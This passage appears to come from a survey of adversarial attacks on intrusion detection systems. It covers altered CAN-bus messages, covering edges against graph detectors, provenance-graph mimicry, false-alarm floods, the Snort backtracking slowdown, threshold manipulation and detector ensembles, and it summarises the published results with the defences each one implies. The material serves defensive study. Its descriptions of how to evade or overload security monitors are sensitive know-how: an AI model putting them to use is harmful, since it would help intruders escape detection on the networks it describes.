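The experiments used two sets of recorded traffic. One came from more than two hours of driving in a Giulia Veloce, with synthetic attacks added. The other contained real attacks that its creators had carried out on a moving car, including false engine speeds and false gear positions. For every attack, three methods searched for altered messages. Two were versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes repeated steps along the gradient. The third, DeepFool, treats the detector's decision boundary as flat and tries to move just past it.

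The white-box attacker in this study had the detector. The grey-box attacker had only the detector's training data, and the black-box attacker had only separate data from a similar car, so both had to train a surrogate detector. The table gives the average fall in the detection rate, in percentage points.

| Search method | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM with shrinking steps | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
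| BIM with ℓ2 steps | 20.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepFool | 30.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Access to the detector itself roughly tripled the effect of the best method. Having the detector's training data gave the attacker almost no advantage over having data from a similar car. The black-box result may somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the "similar car" data came from the other half of the same dataset, and a real attacker's data would probably match the target less closely.

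The individual results behind these averages vary widely. In the worst case that Longari and colleagues highlight, which used the false engine speeds, the simplest detector went from catching every malicious message to catching 15%. A black-box attacker caused the same 85-point fall in five of the six detectors, so full knowledge was not necessary, though CANdito still caught everything. But when the black-box attacker used the same search method and the same type of surrogate on the false gear positions, the detection rate did not fall for any detector. A defender could not have predicted either result from the attacker's level of knowledge.

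Some alterations seemed to make attacks easier to catch. In one grey-box test, the four predicting detectors had detection rates 12 to 17 percentage points higher on the altered messages than on the originals. Longari and colleagues suggest that a poorly aimed change can make an attack more conspicuous. That is plausible in general, but the average size of the change in this test rounds to zero, so it is hard to see how it could have had such a large effect.

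The distances were also sometimes large. One synthetic attack filled messages with random values. With full knowledge, DeepFool reduced one predictor's detection rate on this attack from 89% to 29%, but the largest change to any field in a message averaged 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a large change may hardly matter when the attack consists of random values, but it could matter a great deal to an attack that needs a particular value.

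Longari and colleagues compared plots of the original and altered signals to check whether the altered attacks kept their purpose. Some still moved the signal roughly as the attacker wanted and went completely undetected. Others came so close to what the real control unit would have sent that they were almost the same as no attack. This happened repeatedly with an attack that gradually moves one signal to a false value over 25 messages. The search reduces the difference between the message and the detector's prediction, and the normal message has the smallest difference.

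On that gradual attack, BIM with ℓ2 steps reduced the four predictors' detection rates by 45 to 50 percentage points when the attacker had full knowledge. These figures overstate the danger because they include altered attacks that had lost their effect. The size of the overstatement is unknown, since the plots were compared only qualitatively and the ineffective attacks were not counted. For example, one predictor's rate fell from 63% to 17%, but if half of the newly missed messages had become harmless, the loss that matters to the driver would be 23 points instead of 46.

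An attacker in a real car would also have very little time to search for an altered message, since the search takes many calculations and the network is fast. Longari and colleagues therefore tested whether the attacker could prepare evasive sequences in advance and send them when the traffic looked right. For two of the twelve message types, whose signals changed very slowly, prepared sequences succeeded about 95% of the time when the preceding 38 or so messages were identical to those at the point in the traffic for which the sequence was prepared. For the other ten types, suitable moments were rare. The experiment used recorded traffic, so it could not show how a car would react to the false messages or how that reaction would change later messages.

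### Hiding a connection among other connections

An attacker can sometimes change an attack's surroundings instead of its features. This matters for detectors that represent a network as a graph, where nodes are machines or accounts and edges are interactions between them. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) uses four datasets in which an edge means slightly different things. For example, an edge is a login from one machine to another in data from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), but a flow between two addresses in CI-2017, a laboratory dataset with scripted attacks.

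A graph of network connections can reveal an intruder whose individual connections look ordinary. An adversary can record benign flows and reuse them to carry malicious interactions, so that the flow features match normal traffic exactly. The defender can then use only information about which machines are in contact and how often. For example, a sales laptop that suddenly logs in to a payroll server may stand out even if the login itself looks normal.

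Many of these detectors calculate a machine's representation partly from the machines it has contacted, then score an edge using the representations of the two machines it connects. New connections from the laptop can therefore change the payroll login's score even if the login itself stays the same. If the laptop contacts machines that payroll staff commonly use, its representation may start to resemble a payroll machine's.

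Zhao and Hassan tested attacks altered with covering edges, which are harmless-looking interactions that the attacker adds around a malicious one. Xu and colleagues developed this method in 2023 to disguise suspicious accesses to electronic health records. The method uses the gradient of the detector's score to choose the edges that most help the attack evade detection. An attempt succeeds only if the detector misses the malicious edge and all the added ones.

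They applied it to three detectors, Argus, Euler and VGRNN, on four datasets. VGRNN is a general model for changing graphs that later researchers adapted for intrusion detection. For each of the twelve combinations, they took only the attack edges that the detector had caught, and allowed 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 added edges for each. This avoids counting attacks the detector had already missed as successful evasions. In four combinations, the detector had caught no attack edges, so there was nothing to hide. In six of the remaining eight, the attacker could hide every caught edge. The table gives the smallest number of added edges at which this happened. OpTC is a dataset from a simulated company network.

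| Detector and dataset | Attack edges caught before | Added edges needed to hide all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Argus, LANL | 352 | 2 |
| VGRNN, LANL | 371 | 2 |
| VGRNN, CI-2017 | 3 | 2 |
| Euler, LANL | 407 | 5 |
| Euler, OpTC | 1,059 | 10 |
| Argus, OpTC | 1,053 | 20 |

The result for VGRNN on CI-2017 is weak evidence because the detector had caught only three of 119 attack edges. The two other cases that needed only two added edges involve hundreds of attack edges, but both come from the LANL data, where these detectors did poorly even without an adversary. Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. In its original setup, Argus had an average precision of about 0.1 on LANL, and VGRNN had one of about 0.003. Operators would have had little use for either detector there, and an attacker would have had little need for covering edges. The result for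 Argus on OpTC is more worrying because 20 added edges hid everything the detector had caught, even though its average precision there was 0.76.

Two combinations of detector and dataset resisted the attack better than the others. On OpTC, VGRNN missed 12.5% of the edges it had previously detected when the attacker could add two edges, and 93.8% when the attacker could add 50, so its resistance mainly meant that the attacker had to add more edges. On CI-2017, Argus still detected all 145 edges at every limit tested. This could be because its score depends mostly on the connection itself, so that changing the surroundings has little effect, or because any added edge that would help the attacker also raises an alarm. It could also be because the search failed to find a set of edges that would have worked. The experiment does not establish which explanation is correct.

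Argus resisted the altered attacks on CI-2017, but it was a poor detector there, with an average precision of only 0.002. On two other datasets, the alterations made it miss every attack it had previously caught. Its architecture alone therefore cannot explain its resistance on CI-2017, and a buyer could not rely on a robustness result from someone else's network.

The attacker needs little access, because the added edges are ordinary-looking connections from a machine it already controls. Up to twenty of them would go unnoticed among millions of benign events. The attacker doesn't change the malicious connection, so it keeps its effect, unlike many of the altered car messages. However, the attacker needs full knowledge of the detector to calculate the gradient. Zhao and Hassan therefore treat their numbers as the easiest case for the attacker, but they point out that Wang and colleagues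 (2025) had evaded detectors on the LANL data without such knowledge. The original attacks and the added edges existed only in recorded data, and on a real network a firewall might block some of the connections the search selects.

A detector without graph learning avoids the problem of covering edges but has other weaknesses. Zhao and Hassan built one, GIDS-Lite, which calculates 296 features for each edge from its two endpoints and the history of contact between them. Because the model is simple, they could calculate exactly the smallest change that would hide each detected attack edge. They measured changes in standardised units, which put all features on a common scale. Allowing changes of up to two units lowered the detection rate by 78 percentage points on CI-2017 and by 60 on OpTC.

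These figures assume that the attacker can change any feature, including the block of numbers that identifies the two endpoints. Padding or delaying traffic does not change those numbers, so the attacker would probably have to act from a different machine. When Zhao and Hassan let the attacker change only the contact history, the typical change needed on CI-2017 rose from 1.8 to 7.7 units. On Campus, a dataset from a large organisation's internet gateway, 98% of the detected attack edges became impossible to hide, however large the change. Even these results may overstate what an attacker can do, since some parts of the history can change in only one direction. For example, the number of earlier contacts between two machines can rise but not fall.

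### Graphs of activity on a single machine

Host-based detectors now also use graphs. A provenance graph records which other processes each process on a machine started, which files it read or wrote, and which network connections it opened. This includes much of the information that a list of system calls leaves out. In the earlier mimicry example, the extra read would still make the sequence look normal, but the graph would contain a link from the program to the password file.

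Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) showed in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* that mimicry also works against these detectors. Provenance graphs can be enormous, so detectors reduce them to smaller summaries, such as counts of the small patterns they contain. If an attacker's process also does many things that benign processes do, the attack's own patterns become a small part of the total. The attacker can leave the link to the password file in place and surround it with enough normal activity. On public datasets, the researchers evaded every detector they tested with a 100% success rate, without changing the underlying attack. They also showed that the method was feasible in live attacks.

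As with covering edges, the attacker adds activity without changing the attack, so there is less doubt that it still works than when features are altered. The weakness also lies in how the detector summarises the graph, so the attack may be missed even if the operating system recorded every malicious action correctly. A detector that judged each action separately would be harder to mislead by dilution, but it would lose some of the context that makes provenance graphs useful.

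According to Zhao and Hassan, a more recent re-evaluation by Bilot and colleagues (2025) compared provenance detectors under uniform conditions and found that a simple neural network did as well as or better than much more complicated graph-based systems, so much of that complexity may be unnecessary. The comparison measured detection quality, and a simpler model can still be easy to evade, as GIDS-Lite was. Zhao and Hassan also report opposite findings on robustness for network graphs and provenance graphs, which they attribute to attackers being able to observe the traffic from which a network graph is built. That explanation is difficult to reconcile with the 100% success rate of the mimicry attacks. An attacker who has taken over a process can also observe much of the machine's normal activity, and will often know which common programs run there.

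## How an adversary can turn false alarms against the defender

An adversary who triggers enough false alarms does not have to hide an attack from the detector, because the analysts may never get to the real alarm. In the worked example, ten of a million daily flows are attacks. If an adversary can make 1% of the benign flows raise an alarm, false alarms rise from about 1,000 a day to about 11,000, and precision falls from about 1% to about 0.09%.

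The detector still catches 99% of attacks, but a team that investigates 100 randomly chosen alarms a day will now find an attack about once every eleven days instead of about once a day. The adversary could cause this by sending one harmless flow every nine seconds, provided each one raises an alarm. In one respect this is easier than evasion, because an attack altered to avoid detection must still work, while a harmless flow only has to raise an alarm.

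A flood of alarms can also weaken detection after it ends. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) reports that analysts with too many alerts often ignore them, pass them to colleagues or disable rules. If an analyst disables a rule because of decoys, the detector will miss every real attack that only that rule would have caught.

A low false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic does not protect against decoys. For example, *BARS* (2026) proposes a feature-selection method meant to reduce false alarms. Its threat model assumes an adversary who uses known kinds of attack, does not know the selected features and wants to avoid raising alarms. Its justification, that most malicious traffic belongs to known families, is reasonable for everyday operation, but the model excludes an adversary who wants to raise alarms.

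### Harmless traffic that triggers alarms

Early signature-based detectors usually examined each packet separately, without checking whether it belonged to a real connection. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) exploited this in Snort 1.6.3 with a technique they called "squealing". They wrote a tool that sent packets matching Snort's signatures, and reported that it could reproduce almost 100% of the signatures in the rule files, enough to trigger several hundred different alarms.

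The adversary needed to know the signatures, which anyone could read because Snort is open-source, and needed a way to send packets where the detector would see them. It needed no replies, so it could forge the source addresses. A similar tool called Stick sent packets matching 450 signatures from random addresses within two seconds. At that speed, Stick would need less than five seconds to trigger as many false alarms as the detector in the worked example normally raises in a day.

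Patton and colleagues described other uses for false alarms besides hiding a real attack in a flood of them. Forged addresses can put the blame on an innocent party, and a log full of planted alarms loses its value as evidence. An adversary can also condition the administrator, which takes far fewer false alarms than a flood. The adversary repeats some harmless activity until the administrator learns to dismiss the alarm, then uses the same activity in a real attack.

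Their main remedy was to have the detector track connections. A TCP connection begins with an exchange of three packets, which a sender with a forged address normally cannot complete because the replies go to the forged address. A detector that checks for this exchange can ignore isolated decoy packets. The check does not help with UDP, which has no such exchange, or against an adversary who opens real connections from machines they control. Detectors that classify whole flows are also vulnerable, since Mages and colleagues caused false alarms in trained classifiers by delaying and enlarging the packets of harmless flows.

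*A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* (2025) describes a more recent test, in which a crude flood of pings (short messages that ask a machine to reply) against four machines running Snort produced over 103,000 alerts. All four machines kept working, and Snort kept raising alerts until the pings stopped. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) puts the load of a typical company's security operations centre at over 17,000 alerts a week, so the test produced about six weeks' worth.

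Neither this test nor the squealing experiment recorded what analysts did during a flood of alarms or which real attacks they missed. An adversary can clearly trigger many alarms with little effort, but the claim that analysts then miss attacks rests mostly on calculations of their workload. That evidence is weaker than the evidence for evasion, where many experiments counted the attacks that got through.

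Measuring detection during a flood is also difficult. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) studied detectors that use provenance graphs by attaching extra events to processes involved in recorded attacks. Bilot and colleagues had already observed that such padding can add alarms without hiding the attack. But if the padding triggers an alarm on a malicious process, a test may count this as a detection even though the detector missed the original attack. Experimenters therefore have to record which event caused each alarm.

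### Packets that take too long to examine

An adversary can also overload the detector so that it never examines the attack. Analysts then get no alarm for the attack, even if it is unaltered and matches a signature. Ptacek and Newsham call passive monitors "fail-open" because traffic keeps flowing when the monitor stops working.

An adversary can do this with little traffic. *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (Smith, Estan and Jha, 2006) studied how Snort 2.4.3 handled rules with several conditions. When a later condition failed, Snort went back and tried the next place in the packet where an earlier condition matched. If three conditions each match in 100 places, Snort might have to check a fourth condition a million times before rejecting the packet. About 8% of the more than 3,800 rules were vulnerable to some degree. In the worst case, Snort processed the attack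 traffic about 1.5 million times more slowly than average traffic.

They then tested whether real attacks could get through while Snort was busy. Over five minutes, they tried 300 times to use a Nimda worm exploit that Snort normally recognised, while also sending packets that took Snort a long time to process.

| Costly packets sent | Version of Snort | Exploits detected, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
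| None | Original | 300 |
| Two every 60 seconds | Original | 220 |
| Two every 15 seconds | Original | 6 |
| One every 5 seconds | Original | 4 |
| One every 3 seconds | Original | 0 |
| One every 3 seconds | Repaired | 300 |

The adversary could stop all detection with only 4 kilobits per second of traffic, less than a tenth of a dial-up modem's capacity. This required knowing a vulnerable rule and being able to send packets to a suitable server on the monitored network. The only signs of trouble in Snort were high processor use and an occasional port-scan warning.

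The repaired version remembers which conditions it has tried at which positions and does not try them there again. In a small example, this cut the checks from 43 to 13, and further shortcuts cut them to 5. The repair does not change which packets match a rule, and it increased Snort's memory use by less than 0.1%. Snort's developers adopted it, and MITRE's *CVE-2006-6931* (2006), the public record of the flaw, lists only versions before 2.6.1 as vulnerable.

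Other researchers had proposed a monitor that aborts slow operations or restarts the detector. Smith and colleagues object that this causes periodic lapses in detection. An adversary could presumably time an attack to coincide with one. Fixing the slow algorithm is better, but defenders must find it first. Smith and colleagues had already slowed Snort by a factor of up to 1,000 with a different kind of input, and they knew of no general method for finding all such weaknesses.

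Large volumes of ordinary packets can have a similar effect. *Adaptive Attack Mitigation for IoV Flood Attacks* (2025) measured how a flood of UDP packets affected an attack detector on a server for connected vehicles. The queue grew to 400,000 packets, and the average processing time per packet rose to 4.82 milliseconds. At that rate, clearing the queue would take about 32 minutes. The congestion lasted far longer than the flood.

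The remedy in that experiment was a device in front of the server that controls the rate of incoming packets. This makes sense against a flood, but it would do little against the attack on Snort, which needed only one packet every three seconds.

### Thresholds that follow the number of alarms

The best threshold depends on the base rate, which changes over time. Gu and colleagues therefore proposed estimating the base rate from the share of items that raise an alarm, and adjusting the operating point to match. If a is that share, then a = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, which gives:

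p = (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the worked example, about 1,010 alarms in a million flows lead to a correct estimate of ten attacks. If an adversary adds 10,000 false alarms, the estimate rises to about 10,000 attacks. When attacks seem more common, the current threshold seems to miss more of them, so the detector lowers it. Ordinary traffic then triggers more false alarms, in addition to those the adversary caused.

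The estimate is unreliable even without an adversary. If a new, harmless program causes 100 extra false alarms a day, the estimated number of attacks rises from ten to about 111. At such a low base rate, the estimate mostly reflects small changes in the false-alarm rate.

A detector might adjust its threshold to keep the number of alarms manageable, for example by raising it whenever there are more than 100 a day. An adversary planning an attack that scores 0.9 could then send at least 100 harmless flows that score 0.95, and the threshold would rise above 0.9. The detection rate would fall even though the attack had not changed. This would work only if the decoys scored higher than the attack and the adversary sent enough of them, for long enough, to move the threshold.

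Mages and colleagues warn that adversaries could exploit thresholds that depend on the alarm rate, so they kept the operating point fixed in their experiment. They did not measure such an attack.

Indirect evidence suggests that thresholds can be very sensitive to the data used to set them. Some provenance-based detectors use the highest score from a period of benign activity as the threshold. When Moon and colleagues set this threshold from a smaller sample of the same day's activity, keeping the model and test data the same, one model's median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464. No adversary was involved, and the detector did not adjust itself during operation. But when the threshold depends on a single score, an adversary who can add one unusual, harmless event to the calibration data may be able to raise the threshold.

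The defender could limit how far and how fast the threshold moves, but the threshold would then respond more slowly to real changes. Counting only alarms that an analyst has confirmed would keep decoys out of the estimate when the analyst recognises them, but it would take more of the analysts' time, which is already scarce during a flood of alarms.

### How defenders can respond to a flood

Grouping duplicates works well against a repetitive flood. If one machine sends all 10,000 decoys and they match the same rule, software can show them as one entry with a counter, and the analysts have little more to review than the usual 1,000 false alarms. *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* recommends filtering its ping alerts in a similar way, so the security team can see when the flood began.

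Grouping alarms helps much less against a tool like Stick, which varied both the signatures and the source addresses. Grouping can also hide a real attack that resembles the decoys. Ranking alarms by how rare their events are doesn't fully solve the problem either, because some attackers use ordinary system commands, as *Cutting the Fuse* points out.

A rate limit caps the number of alarms that reach the analysts. With a limit of ten alarms a day per source, only ten of 10,000 decoys from one address get through, but all 10,000 do if the attacker spreads them evenly over 1,000 addresses. An overall limit prevents this, but it may discard an alarm about a real attack. Moon and colleagues replayed recorded activity from one machine with a limit of ten alarms over a moving time window. The limit discarded both alarms that pointed to the attack because earlier alarms had filled the queue. On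 another machine, a limit of ten kept alarms for both attack campaigns, while a limit of five kept alarms for neither.

The first result is meant as a counterexample, not an estimate of how often such limits fail. Still, the queue works the same way whoever causes the earlier alarms, so an adversary who can trigger ten false alarms just before an attack could fill it deliberately. The defender could prioritize alarms with higher scores, but this helps only if the false alarms score lower than the attack.

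The defender can also give less weight to alarms about sources that have caused many false ones. This works if the adversary keeps using the same few addresses. If the adversary forges addresses, the defender ends up distrusting innocent machines, and an automatic response may cut off legitimate users, a danger that Ptacek and Newsham pointed out. The adversary can also send decoys from a trusted machine it has taken over. If the defender then ignores alarms about that machine without blocking its traffic, the adversary can use it for the real attack.

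A flood of alarms also warns the defender. Few harmless events cause ten times the usual number of alarms, so the defender has good reason to save the traffic, call in more staff and check the most valuable machines first. Patton and colleagues therefore expected competent administrators to recognise a Stick attack. But the defender still doesn't know which alarm is real, and an adversary who can easily cause floods may do so on many days without attacking, until the defender stops responding. A few decoys a day would attract little attention and add little work, but could be enough to condition an administrator to ignore alarms. The overload attack on Snort caused no flood of alarms, so the defender also has to monitor the detector's processor use and count the packets it fails to examine.

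## What combining detectors adds and what it cannot add

A defender who does not trust one detector can add another. In a composed detector, each detector outputs yes or no, and a composition rule turns these outputs into one decision. Raguenet and Maziero (2008) give the usual argument for diversity, which is that detectors with different designs can react differently to the same events, so they need not make the same errors. How much this helps against an adversary depends on the composition rule and on how often the detectors fail together.

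### Chains, lists and votes as Boolean rules

Many systems arrange their detectors in a chain. A false-alarm filter, for example, examines only the flows that the main detector has flagged and confirms or cancels each alarm, so a final alarm requires both to flag the flow. A blocklist in front of a detector raises an alarm for every flow that matches it and passes the rest to the detector, so either one can raise an alarm. An allowlist lets matching flows through without further examination.

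| Arrangement | When the system raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| Detector D, then false-alarm filter F | D AND F |
| Blocklist B, then detector D | B OR D |
| Allowlist W, then detector D | (NOT W) AND D |
| Majority vote of D1, D2 and D3 | (D1 AND D2) OR (D1 AND D3) OR (D2 AND D3) |

Mages and colleagues show that any chain of yes/no detectors is equivalent to running the detectors in parallel and combining their outputs with one Boolean rule. For example, an allowlist (W) followed by a blocklist (B) and a detector (D) becomes (NOT W) AND (B OR D). The chain usually takes less computing because the later detectors process only part of the traffic, but it produces the same alarms.

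Systems that combine scores instead of verdicts do not fit this scheme. With a threshold of 0.8 for each detector, scores of 0.95 and 0.70 give the same two verdicts as scores of 0.85 and 0.70, but a system that averages the scores may raise an alarm only for the first pair.

### Two detectors, two rules

Suppose two detectors each have a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and their errors are independent. Whether the first detector flags an attack doesn't change the probability that the second will flag it, and the same is true for benign flows. As before, the network carries a million flows a day, ten of which are attacks.

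Under the OR rule, the system misses an attack only if both detectors miss it, so the detection rate is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%. Under the AND rule, the detection rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the false-alarm rate is 0.001², or one in a million. The table also gives the results when an adversary interferes with only the first detector.

| Situation | Rule | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
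|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | none | 90% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| No interference | OR | 99% | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| No interference | AND | 81% | 1 | 89% |
| First detector's detection rate falls to 10% | OR | 91% | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| First detector's detection rate falls to 10% | AND | 9% | 1 | 47% |
| First detector's false-alarm rate rises to 5% | OR | 99% | 51,000 | 0.02% |
| First detector's false-alarm rate rises to 5% | AND | 81% | 50 | 14% |

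Each rule protects against one kind of error and exposes the system to the other. An attacker has to fool only the easier of the two detectors to go unnoticed under AND, or to cause false alarms under OR.

Without an adversary, the AND rule looks far better than OR because it misses about two more attacks a day but removes nearly all the false alarms. Even when decoys set off the first detector, AND has much higher precision than a single detector that nobody is attacking. Low base rates therefore favor AND, although a single successful evasion does the most damage under that rule.

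Adding a third detector of the same quality and taking a majority vote would soften this trade-off, because the adversary would have to fool two detectors to do serious harm. Without interference, the vote catches 97% of attacks and raises about three false alarms a day. If the adversary evades one detector as above, the system still catches 83% of attacks. If the adversary instead drives one detector's false-alarm rate to 5%, the system raises about 100 false alarms a day.

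Real pairs of detectors present the same choice. In *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems*, Algaith assessed pairs of systems running in parallel, in some settings that favour catching attacks and others that favour letting legitimate traffic through.

### When detectors fail together

All these figures assume that the detectors' errors are independent, and even a small positive correlation can greatly reduce precision. In the example, only 0.1% of the flows that trigger a false alarm in the first detector also trigger one in the second. If the share were 1%, the AND rule would raise ten false alarms a day instead of one, and its precision would fall from 89% to about 45%. At 10%, there would be 100 false alarms a day and the precision would be about 7%. An overlap of 10% seems plausible, because an unusual but harmless backup program may well trigger both detectors.

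For OR, the danger is that both detectors miss the same attacks. Let m be the share of attacks that the first detector misses, and t the share of those that the second also misses. The system's detection rate is then:

TPR = 1 − m·t

If an attacker evades the first detector 90% of the time, the OR rule catches 91% of attacks when t is 10%, 55% when t is 50%, and 19% when t is 90%. That last figure is little more than the 10% the first detector catches alone.

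Altered attacks often raise t because of transfer, in which a change that fools one model also fools another. Models that learn from similar data tend to draw similar boundaries between attacks and benign activity, so a change that moves an attack across one model's boundary may move it across another's. Shared features have a similar effect. If both detectors rely on mean packet size, padding the packets affects both, even if one is a neural network and the other a set of decision trees. A defender who measures the system's diversity by counting algorithms will then overestimate it.

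### How much information the final decision keeps

The information-theoretic measure C_ID is the share of the initial uncertainty about whether an item is an attack that the final output removes. It can show where a composed detector loses information. The original framework treats detection as a sequence of steps, each of which can lose information but not add it. A false-alarm filter processes the flow again using its own features, so it can recover information that the first detector lost and therefore does not fit into the sequence as an extra step.

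Mages and colleagues avoid this problem by using the side-by-side form. The sequence then runs from the true status X to all the features Z, then to the full set of detector outputs C, and then to the final decision Y. They define the classification capability C_C as I(X;C)/H(X) and the feature representation capability C_R as I(X;Z)/H(X), and it follows that:

C_ID ≤ C_C ≤ C_R

A rule for combining detectors can use only the information in their outputs, and the detectors can use only the information in their features. Adding a second detector leaves C_R unchanged if it uses the same features as the first or features calculated from them, such as averages over the same sequence of packets, although an attacker may find those averages harder to shift.

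The gap between C_C and C_ID is the composition loss. In the example with two independent detectors, one detector alone has a C_ID of 0.47, and the two outputs together have a C_C of 0.85. Combining them with the AND rule gives a C_ID of 0.76, a loss of 0.09. The OR rule gives 0.49, a loss of 0.36, because it treats one alarm the same as two, even though a flow with two alarms has an 89% chance of being an attack and a flow with one alarm has about a 0.09% chance.

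The loss can grow during an attack. When the first detector's detection rate falls to 10%, C_C falls to 0.50, but the C_ID of the AND rule falls to 0.07. The second detector alone would still provide 0.47, so the AND rule discards most of the remaining information. Mages and colleagues also found this kind of loss in their own four-part system.

They also define the classifier gain, which is the further share of uncertainty that a detector removes once the other outputs are known. In the example, the second detector's gain is 0.85 − 0.47 = 0.38, less than the 0.47 it would remove alone. This indicates redundancy, meaning the two detectors provide some of the same information. A defender may want this redundancy because one detector can then stand in for the other. After the attack on the first detector, the second detector's gain rises from 0.38 to 0.47. If the attack transfers to the second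 detector, however, both lose information at once and the redundancy is of little use.

Synergy is the opposite case, in which a detector adds more to a combination than it provides alone. Suppose one detector flags all activity outside office hours and another flags the machines of night-shift staff. Neither output is much use alone, but together they reveal a day worker's machine that is active at night. An intruder who waits until morning defeats the first detector and makes the second nearly useless, so the total loss can exceed what the first detector contributed on its own.

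Comparing a detector's gain with its separate capability shows only the net effect of redundancy and synergy. If a system contains both, they can cancel out, and a defender who sees no difference might wrongly conclude that the detectors contribute independently.

### Choosing the rule with likelihood ratios

There are many more rules than AND and OR. With n detectors there are 2ⁿ combinations of outputs, and a rule may assign an alarm or no alarm to each, which makes 16 possible rules for two detectors and 65,536 for four. Gu, Cárdenas and Lee (2008), in *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, offer a way to choose among them without trying them all. The method gives each combination the same score as the alarm ranking mentioned earlier, its likelihood ratio:

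l = P(outputs | attack) / P(outputs | benign)

The system then raises an alarm for every combination whose ratio exceeds a threshold. This gives the highest possible detection rate for any false-alarm rate on the resulting curve. With n detectors, the best ROC curve generally contains only 2ⁿ + 1 rules (17 for four detectors), including the two trivial rules of always and never raising an alarm.

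In the example, the ratio is about 810,000 for two alarms, 90 for one alarm and 0.01 for none. If a missed attack again costs as much as c false alarms, the cheapest threshold is:

τ = (1 − p) / (c·p)

When a missed attack is as harmful as 1,000 false alarms (c = 1,000), the threshold τ is about 100. A single alarm falls below that threshold, so AND is the better rule. OR becomes the better rule once a missed attack is more harmful than about 1,110 false alarms. A small change in the estimated harm of a missed attack can therefore reverse the defender's choice between the two rules.

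If the detectors are not independent, the best rule may be neither of these. In an illustration by Gu and colleagues, the ratio is 5 when both detectors raise an alarm, 2 when neither does, and below 1 when only one does. Independent detectors could not produce these ratios. For some thresholds, the best rule is then to raise an alarm when both detectors do or when neither does.

They also tested the method on half an hour of web traffic from a university department, with added attacks. The detectors were Snort, PAYL and NetAD, an anomaly detector that models the values of 48 bytes at fixed positions. According to the estimated ratios, an alarm from PAYL alone deserved priority over an alarm from Snort and NetAD without PAYL. A majority vote would have ignored the PAYL alarm and reported the joint one.

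This method needs the right probabilities to be optimal, and an adversary can change them. When the attacker in the example evades the first detector, the ratio for an alarm from the second detector alone rises from 90 to about 810, while the ratio for an alarm from the first alone falls to 10. With c at 1,000, the system should now raise an alarm whenever the second detector does, but a defender who still uses the old ratios will keep using AND. The best rule can also change with the base rate. In an example from Mages and colleagues, the rule with the highest C_ID at a base rate of 20% was different from the one at 0.1%. Updating the rule during operation could help, but an adversary may be able to manipulate the updates.

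### Searching for a change that fools every detector

An adversary who knows all the detectors can search for one change that works against all of them, without relying on transfer. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017), an early study of this problem in image recognition, examined whether several weak defences against altered images add up to a strong one.

One experiment combined three published detectors of altered images and flagged an image if any of them did. The attacker had full knowledge of the system and treated the three as a single detector whose score was the highest of their scores. Fooling the image classifier alone required an average ℓ2 change of 0.11. Fooling it and all three detectors required 0.18, about 60% more, and people still could not see the change.

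They also built altered images against each of the three detectors and tested them on the other two. Two of the detectors were classifiers trained to recognise altered images, and the third detected unusual activity in the last hidden layer of the image classifier. Images that fooled one of the trained classifiers also fooled the third detector 92% or 96% of the time, depending on the classifier. Images built against the third detector fooled the trained classifiers only 18% and 21% of the time. Between the two trained classifiers, images that fooled one also fooled the other 43% of the time in one direction and 51% in the other.

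He and colleagues partly attribute the combination's weakness to this transfer. It explains why the third detector added little, but combining the other two so that either could flag an image would still have caught around half of the images built against only one of them. An attacker who searched against all three detectors at once got past that protection too.

Ensembles whose parts were meant to complement each other did not do much better. One compared an image classifier's output on the original image with its output on simplified versions. On handwritten digits, evading this ensemble took a change 23% larger than fooling the classifier when only the stronger simplification was applied, but on small colour photographs the change needed was smaller. Evading another ensemble, made up of specialised classifiers, took a change 81% larger than fooling an ordinary classifier. He et al. judged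 all these changes small because the images still looked normal.

That standard does not carry over to network traffic, where an attacker may run out of bandwidth or time long before anyone would notice a difference by eye. If evading one detector takes 20% more bandwidth and the attacker can use at most 25% more, raising the requirement by 60%, to 32%, would prevent evasion. Experiments with images cannot show whether adding detectors raises the requirement that much on a real network, so this has to be tested on network traffic.

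*ATHENA* (2020) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about combining weak defences for images, provided they are many and diverse. It trains each classifier on images transformed in a different way and combines their predictions. Different transformations worked against different types of attack, and it was difficult to find two or three that worked against all types. This is a reason to use more than the three detectors in the OR experiment, though an attacker who knows every member of a larger ensemble can still include them all in the search.

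### Votes among network detectors

Combining detectors can improve ordinary detection. Parikh and Chen (2008) combined classifiers that used different sources of information about the same activity, and reported better results than any previously published. Studies of network traffic gave mixed results on whether combining detectors also helps against an adversary who adapts to the combination. According to Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Rigaki and Garcia found that voting ensembles did not necessarily resist altered attacks better than single models, while Debicha and colleagues found an improvement.

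Alatawi's September 2026 study used flow records from a collection that merges several datasets and covers twenty kinds of attack. Alatawi used eight search methods to alter the features of attack flows until the flows fooled a surrogate neural network, then tested the altered flows on fifteen detectors, including the surrogate. Three of the methods transferred especially well, with median success rates of 82% to 88% across the detectors.

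Combining the nine detectors that had done best on unaltered traffic produced ensembles about as easy to evade as the average single detector. Altered attacks evaded a majority vote 60% of the time, an average of the detectors' probabilities 55% of the time, and a model trained to combine the detectors 52% of the time. For the average single detector, the study gives an evasion rate of 41% in one place and 56% in another, but the detection rates it reports fit 56%. Those detection rates also imply that the best single detector, a tree-based model called LGBM, missed only about 25% of the altered attacks.

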